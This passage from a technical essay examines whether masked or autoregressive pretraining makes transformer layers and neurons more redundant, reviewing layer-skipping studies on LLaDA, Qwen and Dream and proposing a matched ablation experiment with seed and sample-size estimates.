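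The main exception was deleting the first layer, which made the models' predictions almost uninformative, probably because later layers can't work without its output. Deleting a middle layer did far less harm, and swapping two middle layers did even less. Swapping should have been very harmful if every layer depended on the finished output of the one before, so the middle layers of these models aren't strictly sequential, even though the models were trained on next-token prediction.

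Lad and colleagues think residual connections are part of the reason models can tolerate losing a layer. Removing one layer leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, so the model can behave like a group of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. BERT has residual connections too, so if this explanation is right, models trained with either objective should be somewhat robust to layer removal.

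Earlier work on masked models found something similar. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet could each lose their top six layers and still score within 1 to 3 points of the full model on most language-understanding tasks. On sentence similarity, BERT lost 0.34 points, XLNet 0.56 and RoBERTa 0.95. On duplicate-question detection, BERT lost 0.72 points and the other two lost nothing.

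These small losses are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem, because the researchers fine-tuned the shortened models on each task. The remaining layers could learn to compensate partly for the removed ones, as in the pruning experiments by Lo and colleagues. The losses also didn't differ much by training objective, since XLNet did about as well as the two masked models. Depth seemed to matter more, as the six-layer DistilBERT became much worse on several tasks when it lost half its layers.

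### Dropout is not necessary for self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout gave GPT-2 its backup heads. But the Hydra effect occurs in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary. Much weaker evidence comes from the comments on the forum post *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, where one participant mentions signs of backup heads in GPT-Neo and another describes GPT-Neo as a model without dropout.

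McGrath and colleagues note that robustness to ablation seems wasteful, because a model never loses a layer in normal use. They speculate, without testing the idea, that training might occasionally break a component for a while, which would encourage backups, as dropout does.

Dropout could still strengthen redundancy. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more robust to losing a layer than Pythia, and they suspect dropout is one reason. Another possible reason is that a GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters, so deleting it removes less. The two model families share a training objective, so at least some of the variation in robustness has causes other than the objective.

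GPT-2 is unusual in another way that may involve dropout. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of autoregressive models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear by 21%, so the model learned it.

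GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this could be because both have dropout after their attention and feed-forward blocks. A layer that corrects its neighbour would be less useful if dropout had randomly changed what it needed to correct. Whatever the reason, results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer autoregressive models.

None of these studies trained the same model with and without dropout. BERT's pretraining also used dropout, so the mere presence of dropout would not explain why BERT and GPT-2 differed in the experiment by Haider and colleagues.

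### LLaDA can skip more layers than Qwen

The most direct comparison of the two objectives at the level of layers is by Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They compared LLaDA-8B with Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B. To find layers that might be dispensable, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after each layer:

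$$s_l = \frac{h^{(l-1)} \cdot h^{(l)}}{\|h^{(l-1)}\|\,\|h^{(l)}\|}.$$

A similarity of 1 means the layer did not change the direction of the hidden state. In LLaDA, the similarity was above 0.95 throughout roughly the first 13 of its 32 layers. Qwen and Dream had no such plateau, and their profiles were very similar.

Goel and colleagues then skipped the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. They passed each skipped layer's input straight to the next layer, without retraining the model. For example, if layers 3, 4 and 7 had similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and they were skipping two layers, they would skip 3 and 7.

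They tested the models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the four.

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 101.5% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.3% | 42.8% | 4.8% |
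| Dream-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 28.8% | 4.0% |
| Dream-7B-base | 78.3% | 64.8% | 17.3% |

The difference between LLaDA and Qwen is too large to be noise, and depth alone doesn't explain it. Removing six layers takes out 19% of LLaDA's 32 layers and 21% of Qwen's 28, but LLaDA kept 74% of its score even after losing eight layers, a quarter of the network.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much performance Qwen, the autoregressive model, retains when two layers are skipped. The introduction gives about 63%, but the results section gives 85%, which matches the scores for individual tasks. If the 85% figure is right, Qwen does about as well as the Dream models with two layers skipped, and its steep decline begins when more are skipped.

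Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training, rather than architecture alone, makes layers redundant. LLaDA's results fit this conclusion, but Dream's make it much less certain.

### Dream has the same objective and Qwen's fragility

Dream is the closest to a controlled test in this comparison, because it has Qwen's architecture and began with Qwen's weights. With four layers skipped, Dream's Instruct version did worse than Qwen on all four tasks. On GSM8K, it kept 18% of its score, while Qwen kept 42%. This suggests that diffusion training does not reliably make layers redundant, since that redundancy should have made Dream more robust than Qwen.

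The base version of Dream did better than Qwen with four or six layers removed. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that diffusion training partly restructured the model. But they compared it with Qwen's Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions, and did not test Qwen's base version. The two versions of Dream differ by 36 points with four layers removed, so instruction training may matter more here than the objective.

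Dream and LLaDA share a training objective, bidirectional attention, and a way of generating text by filling in blanks over several steps. These three features were not enough to make Dream, which started from Qwen, tolerate skipped layers.

Goel and colleagues attribute this to a lasting imprint from Qwen's original training. That is plausible, and the similarity profiles support it. The objective might shape a model's layers early in training, when they are still taking on their roles, and have less influence later. Dream's diffusion training may also have been too short to undo what Qwen had learned.

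But something else about LLaDA could be responsible. It differs from the other two models in architecture and pretraining data, and it is the only one of the three trained on diffusion from the start. The results from Dream can't rule out an effect of architecture, because Dream uses Qwen's architecture. A second diffusion model trained from scratch, with Qwen's architecture, would make the case much stronger.

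### Generating an answer can magnify the difference

The tests by Goel and colleagues require a complete answer, in which one mistake can make everything after it wrong. A modest drop in the quality of each prediction can therefore cause a large drop in test scores. For example, if each token has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal error, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. If skipping layers raises that chance to 1%, the answer is correct about 37% of the time.

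Qwen may seem so much more fragile than the autoregressive models that Lad and colleagues tested because the tests differed. Lad and colleagues deleted one layer and checked single tokens, while Goel and colleagues skipped several layers and checked whole answers.

Qwen must also commit to each token before it produces the next, while LLaDA can keep the predictions it is most confident about and return to the others once it has more context. This could hide some of the damage from missing layers, even if each forward pass were degraded as much as Qwen's. It does not protect every model, since Dream generates text in the same way and is still fragile.

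LLaDA's results suggest that its robustness to skipped layers depends partly on the generation method. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score, but only 68% when Goel and colleagues used the same weights with dual cache, a faster method that reuses stored results between steps. Measuring the loss on single tokens would show how much of the robustness comes from the network and how much from the way LLaDA builds an answer.

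Qwen's baseline is also in some doubt. Before any skipping, it solved 62% of the GSM8K problems, while Dream-7B-base, which was initialized from Qwen's weights, solved 74%. The prompts or the answer-extraction method may have suited Qwen poorly. If so, some of its failures after skipping could reflect answer-format problems as well as worse reasoning.

### A spare layer is not a spare copy of a concept

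A layer can still contribute when the cosine similarity is high. If its contribution is at right angles to the hidden state and a third as long, the similarity is still 0.95. A few neurons with very large values can hide even larger changes in the others. If a hidden state with two neurons changes from (100, 1) to (100, −1), the second neuron's value has reversed sign, but the similarity is 0.9998. Goel and colleagues found some tokens whose hidden states were far larger than the rest.

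Blanks could also affect the comparison, because LLaDA processes many of them, all starting with the same token vector, while Qwen processes only real tokens. This may partly explain why neighbouring positions in LLaDA's early layers look so alike, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a sign that each position represents the whole text. The blanks are less likely to explain the plateau across layers, which stayed largely the same as LLaDA filled them in.

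The layers that the skip rule removes barely change the direction of the hidden state in LLaDA but change it more in Qwen, so skipping six layers is probably a larger intervention in Qwen. Goel and colleagues tried skipping random layers only in LLaDA, which was much less robust to this than to their rule. With six random layers missing, it kept 77% of its score on GSM8K and 36% on HumanEval, compared with 94% and 83% under the rule.

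One result does look like redundancy between layers. When Goel and colleagues skipped eight of LLaDA's layers, the model retained 94% of its GSM8K performance if no two skipped layers could be adjacent, but 40% if they could. Neighbouring layers may be able to replace each other, so that losing one does little harm but losing both does a lot. However, the two rules also chose different layers, so the drop could have come from removing a few that were individually important.

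Even if layers really are redundant, that does not show how many neurons hold a concept. Suppose layer 3 writes the topic of a text into a single neuron, and the next ten layers leave that neuron unchanged. The residual stream carries the value forward, so skipping any of those ten layers does not affect the topic. But zeroing that neuron after layer 13 erases the topic, because the model has no other copy of it.

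Conversely, a model might need every layer to work out the topic, then store the result in hundreds of neurons. It would fail if any layer were removed but survive the loss of most of those neurons. Skipping layers tests how a model computes a concept, whereas Haider and colleagues tested the resulting representation.

The comparison between LLaDA and Qwen therefore bears more on the "more sequential" part of the suggestion about GPT-2 than on the "less redundant" part. If each layer counts as a step, Qwen does seem to depend on more steps than LLaDA does. Dream depends on its layers as heavily as Qwen does, despite its diffusion training.

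## What experiment would confirm or refute the explanation?

A fair test would vary the training objective and the attention mask separately, repeat each training run from several random starting points, and apply the same readout and ablations to every model. This is affordable at the size of BERT and GPT-2, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Researchers have, however, trained pairs of models that avoid most of the confounds in comparing BERT with GPT-2.

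### Paired models that already exist

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin suite, which pairs a masked model with an autoregressive model at each size. The paper gives configurations for six sizes (17, 32, 68, 150 and 400 million parameters, and 1 billion), although its introduction mentions only five pairs. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers, width, tokenizer, normalisation, dropout and training texts. They differ only in objective and attention mask. The masked models were trained with 30% of tokens hidden for most of training and 15% in the final phase.

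The 1B models were trained on about 667 billion tokens and the others on about 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints for each model, along with the texts in training order, so researchers could look for when during training a difference in redundancy appears.

They also switched each finished model to the other objective and trained it for another 50 billion tokens, or a third of that for the 1B models. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

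| Size | Masked | Autoregressive | Autoregressive, then masked | Masked, then autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 400M | 91.3% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| 1B | 91.8% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

Masked training barely helped the autoregressive models on this task, and at the two larger sizes it made them slightly worse. The models that started with the masked objective kept part of their advantage after switching. But on document retrieval, switching to masked training closed about 65% of the gap at 400M and 93% at 1B. So the task affects how much of the original objective's effect remains after a switch.

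Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. Fifteen of them form the basic comparison, with one autoregressive model and four masked models at each size. The four masked models were trained with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens hidden, respectively. All fifteen trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The other 23 vary the length of training or switch from the autoregressive to the masked objective. The 210-million-parameter models have 12 layers and 768 neurons per layer, like BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2.

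The masked models generally did better at understanding text. At 610M parameters, with 40% of tokens hidden, the masked model averaged 87.0% on sentence classification and the autoregressive model 83.6%. On question answering, the masked model had an F1 score of 62.8, compared with 42.1 for the autoregressive model. The autoregressive model was slightly better at labelling names, learned faster early in training and was less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning.

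For a fixed amount of training, starting with the autoregressive objective and finishing with the masked one worked better than masked training alone. Weller and colleagues attribute this to the short training runs, because a model trained with the autoregressive objective learns from every token and so gets more out of limited data. The length of training after the switch, relative to the training before it, could also matter. The longest continuation by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues was about 52 billion tokens, half as long as the original training, while 50 billion tokens is only 2.5% of the original training for most Ettin models.

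Both suites change the objective and the attention mask together, and have only one pretraining run per configuration. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, but this does not measure how much results vary between pretraining runs. On one question-answering dataset, their 1B masked models scored 73.0 with 20% of tokens hidden, 66.1 with 30% and 75.0 with 40%. The dip at 30% could be chance variation between pretraining runs, although the 610M models have a similar dip.

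There seems to be no published ablation study on either suite. The closest work is the layer-skipping experiment by Goel and colleagues, which did not use paired models. An easy first step would be to repeat the gate experiment by Bernas and colleagues on the 210M models, which closely follow EuroBERT's design under both objectives.

### Four kinds of model instead of two

To separate the objective from the attention mask, researchers need all four combinations. Artetxe and colleagues have shown that each can be trained.

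| | Causal mask | Bidirectional mask |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive objective | Ordinary next-token model | Prefix language model |
| Masked objective | Masked model with placeholders moved to the end | Ordinary masked model |

The prefix model and the causal masked model were trained only at 125 and 355 million parameters. The prefix model is an imperfect match for the ordinary next-token model because its bidirectional opening has a random length, so it learns to predict only about half of the text on average. It also predicted text slightly worse, with a perplexity of 22.75 at 125 million parameters, compared with 22.23 for the ordinary model (lower is better). Researchers could test whether predicting fewer tokens matters by training another next-token model and computing the loss on only a random half of its tokens.

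Each model should keep its own attention mask during the test, and the prefix model should receive the whole input in its bidirectional part. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead fine-tuned all their models with bidirectional attention, including those trained only with a causal mask. That is reasonable for comparing task performance, but an ablation after such fine-tuning would also reflect how well each model had adapted to a new mask.

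Training twenty 125M models, five of each kind, would be feasible. By the estimates of Artetxe and colleagues, it would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than half as many as a single 6.7B model in the same study. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a matched pair of models, one trained with the autoregressive objective in 108 minutes and the other with masked diffusion in 113 minutes. A smaller pilot with ten runs of each could be done in about 37 hours on the same hardware.

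In that pair, the autoregressive model learned faster but also began to overfit earlier. After the same number of steps, one model could therefore be past its best while the other is still improving, so researchers should also test each model at the checkpoint where it predicts unseen text best.

### The same readout, position and concepts

After pretraining, the researchers freeze the model and train a linear classifier for each concept, using the same procedure, data and weight penalty for every model. They then freeze the classifier too, so that it cannot adapt to the ablation. Its weights will still differ between models because their neurons differ.

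The classifier should use the hidden state at a marker after the end of the text, where models with either attention mask can attend to the whole text. Artetxe and colleagues used this position when fine-tuning all their models. The experiment should also ablate each model at the same relative depths, such as halfway and three-quarters of the way up. In Ettin, halfway is layer 11 of 22 at 150M and layer 14 of 28 at 400M.

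Every model should identify the chosen concepts equally well before any ablation. Film-review sentiment is a good candidate because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report similar SST-2 scores for their 610M-parameter models, 91.1% for the autoregressive model and 91.4% for the masked one. MNLI is a poor candidate because the autoregressive model scores 75.5% and the masked one 82.6%. These scores come from fine-tuned models, so the researchers would have to check them again with frozen ones.

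The researchers should match the models' starting margins (the correct answer's lead over the alternative in logits) as well as their accuracy, because a model with a smaller margin will make errors sooner under ablation. They should also choose the concepts on different texts from those they use for the ablations. Otherwise, they might select concepts on which one model happened to do unusually well.

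### Removing neurons step by step

The main ablation should be in a middle layer, with the later layers running normally before the readout, because an ablation directly before a linear readout can't detect interchangeable copies.

The procedure for each concept would be:

1. Rank the neurons by how much their averages differ between texts with and without the concept, after putting all neurons on the same scale. Also draw 20 random orders.
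2. Replace each neuron alone and record the drop in margin.
3. Replace growing sets of neurons, from 5% to 100%, in both the ranked and the random orders.
4. Do this once with mean values and once with values from other texts.
5. Repeat the ablation at every position in the text instead of only at the end marker.
6. Record accuracy, confidence and margin at each step.

Repeating the experiment without ablating the few neurons with extremely large values would also test whether those neurons cause the gap between models.

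The experiment should compare whole curves because a single point can be misleading. In the layer-skipping experiment by Goel and colleagues, Dream's base version kept 48% of its score on one set of programming tasks with two layers missing, and Qwen kept 77%. With three layers missing, Dream kept 91% and Qwen 65%. Two researchers who each tested only one of these settings could have drawn opposite conclusions.

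### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the concept is sport and every model starts with a margin of 4 logits. The researchers replace random neurons in layer 6 at the end marker. The invented results below show what share of that margin remains in two of the four kinds of model.

| Neurons replaced | Autoregressive, causal | Masked, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
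| 50% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Some of the margin remains even when all the neurons at the end marker are replaced, because later layers can recover the concept from other words. The masked model's area is 0.12 larger. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether the objective or the attention mask is responsible, but we can by including the other two kinds of model.

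| Invented areas | Causal mask | Bidirectional mask |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive objective | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Masked objective | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The effect of the objective is the average difference between the rows:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.54-0.50)+(0.62-0.58)] = 0.04.$$

The effect of the mask is the average difference between the columns:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.58-0.50)+(0.62-0.54)] = 0.08.$$

Two-thirds of the original gap would therefore come from the attention mask.

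Single-neuron ablations help distinguish copies from spare evidence. Replacing half the neurons together lowers the autoregressive model's score by 2.1 logits and the masked model's by 1.6. If the drops from replacing the same neurons one at a time add up to 2.0 logits in the autoregressive model and 0.9 in the masked one, then the interactions, meaning the joint drop minus that sum, are 0.1 and 0.7. The masked model's neurons would then compensate for one another much more, as the original claim predicts.

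### Switching the objective within one model

A second test compares two objectives from the same starting weights. Researchers train two copies of a pretrained model on the same texts for the same number of steps, one with its original objective and the other with a new one. If the objective affects redundancy, the switched copy's ablation curve should move towards the curve of models trained on the new objective from the start.

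The Ettin suite includes models that switched training objectives but not matching copies that continued with the original objective. Without these copies, researchers can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of extra training. Ettin's switch to masked training is also unusual because the model predicts each hidden token from the position before it, as an autoregressive model would. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues continued training both an autoregressive and a masked model with the ordinary masked objective. Comparing their models would show whether masked training makes the two more alike, although the autoregressive model's attention mask also changes when it switches.

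*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of autoregressive and masked diffusion objectives, which can run with either a causal mask or a bidirectional prefix. Researchers could isolate the mask's effect at test time by running the same ablation on the same weights with each mask. The prefix mask nearly always gave better task scores when the models were optimally trained, so researchers would need to match the starting margins here too.

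If switching has no effect, that alone would not refute the explanation. The objective may matter mostly early in training, which could explain why Dream stayed about as fragile as Qwen after its diffusion training. Some of the models by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues spent 25%, 50% or 75% of their training on the autoregressive objective before switching to the masked one. If early training has a lasting effect, robustness should decrease as the autoregressive phase gets longer.

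### How many seeds and concepts?

Five pretraining seeds for each of the four kinds of model and about 20 concepts would be a sensible starting point. The right number of seeds depends on how much the area under the curve varies between runs, which nobody seems to have measured for this kind of test. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the researchers want to detect an objective effect of size $\delta$, they need approximately

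$$n = 7.8\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds for each kind of model. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With the invented effect of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03, $n$ is 4.4, which rounds up to five. If the standard deviation is 0.06, they need 18. A pilot with a few seeds should therefore come first.

Even for a simple comparison of two kinds of model, three seeds each are too few to rely on rankings alone. If the two kinds did not differ, all three runs of one would still rank above all three of the other 10% of the time, counting both possible orders. With four seeds each, this would happen about 3% of the time.

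Additional concepts cannot replace additional seeds, so the 28 classes that Haider and colleagues tested do not make up for having only one pretrained model per objective. Suppose the area varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 for all concepts together, and by a further 0.10 for each concept separately. The standard deviation of a run's average over $k$ concepts is then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.02^2 + \frac{0.10^2}{k}}.$$

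This is 0.102 with one concept, 0.030 with 20 and 0.022 with 100, so most of the reduction comes from the first 20. The 20 concepts should include both topics of whole texts and properties of words, such as tense, because the objective may affect them differently.

The experiment also needs enough test texts to keep random error small. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, LLaDA's score on MATH500 was 87% of its original value with four layers missing, 105% with five and 97% with six. With 500 problems and a starting accuracy of 38%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, or 6% of the original score, so much of this variation could be due to chance. With 2,000 texts per concept, the standard error of the accuracy would be at most 1.1 percentage points.

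### Which results would support or refute the claim?

Two more comparisons on the same pretrained models would test the other explanations for the original result. In one, the autoregressive models make predictions through their output vocabulary, as GPT-2 did, instead of through the linear classifier. In the other, all models get the same fine-tuning before the ablation, with the same dropout and several learning rates.

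The researchers should also decide beforehand how small an effect would count as negligible. The table uses 0.04 as an example. With five seeds of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval for the objective's effect would extend about 0.03 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out an effect of 0.04.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Masked models keep more of the margin under both attention masks and have larger interactions; switched models move towards their new objective | The objective affects redundancy, as claimed |
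| Bidirectional models keep more under both objectives, but not when every position is ablated | The attention mask explains the gap, through copies at other positions |
| The gap appears only when autoregressive models answer through the vocabulary | The readout explains the gap |
| Frozen models are equally robust, but fine-tuned ones differ | Fine-tuning explains the gap |
| Masked models keep more of the margin, but interactions are equal | Masked models have more spare evidence, not more copies |
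| The gap appears only with one ranking or replacement value | The ablation method explains the gap |
| The objective's effect is between −0.04 and 0.04, with the whole confidence interval inside that range | The claim is refuted for models of this size |
| Autoregressive models keep more of the margin and have larger interactions | The claim is refuted, and the opposite is true |

Several causes could contribute at once, as in the invented example. If the attention mask explained the whole gap, GPT-2 would still be less robust than BERT for a reason related to its training. Because ordinary autoregressive models nearly always have causal masks, the prediction about them could then be right even though the explanation was wrong.

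The claim that GPT-2's concepts are "more sequential" needs a separate test on layers instead of neurons. Researchers could skip layers one at a time and in pairs, then calculate the interaction for each pair. If autoregressive training makes layers depend more on one another, the interactions should be lower in autoregressive models than in masked ones under both attention masks.

### Larger models

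A clear result at 125M parameters would not show whether the same holds for models with many billions. In the Pythia models, early storage of information for later tokens increased with size, so autoregressive models might become more redundant as they grow. Ettin could show whether a gap widens or narrows between 17M and 1B, but its larger models are usually wider and deeper, so it would be hard to tell which caused the change. The 400M and 1B models have the same number of layers and differ only in width, but the 1B models were trained on only a third as much data.

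Repeating the full experiment at a larger size would take much more computation. Based on estimates by Artetxe and colleagues, twenty 6.7B models would need about 50 times as much as twenty 125M models. Goel and colleagues knew of only one diffusion model trained from scratch, LLaDA-8B, that was comparable to autoregressive models of its size. One model is not enough to estimate how much training runs differ.

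Large models also usually go through instruction training. The difference between Dream's two versions suggests that this training may change their redundancy. Researchers could measure the effect by ablating a large model before and after instruction training, but without a paired model they could not attribute the remaining redundancy to the large model's original objective.
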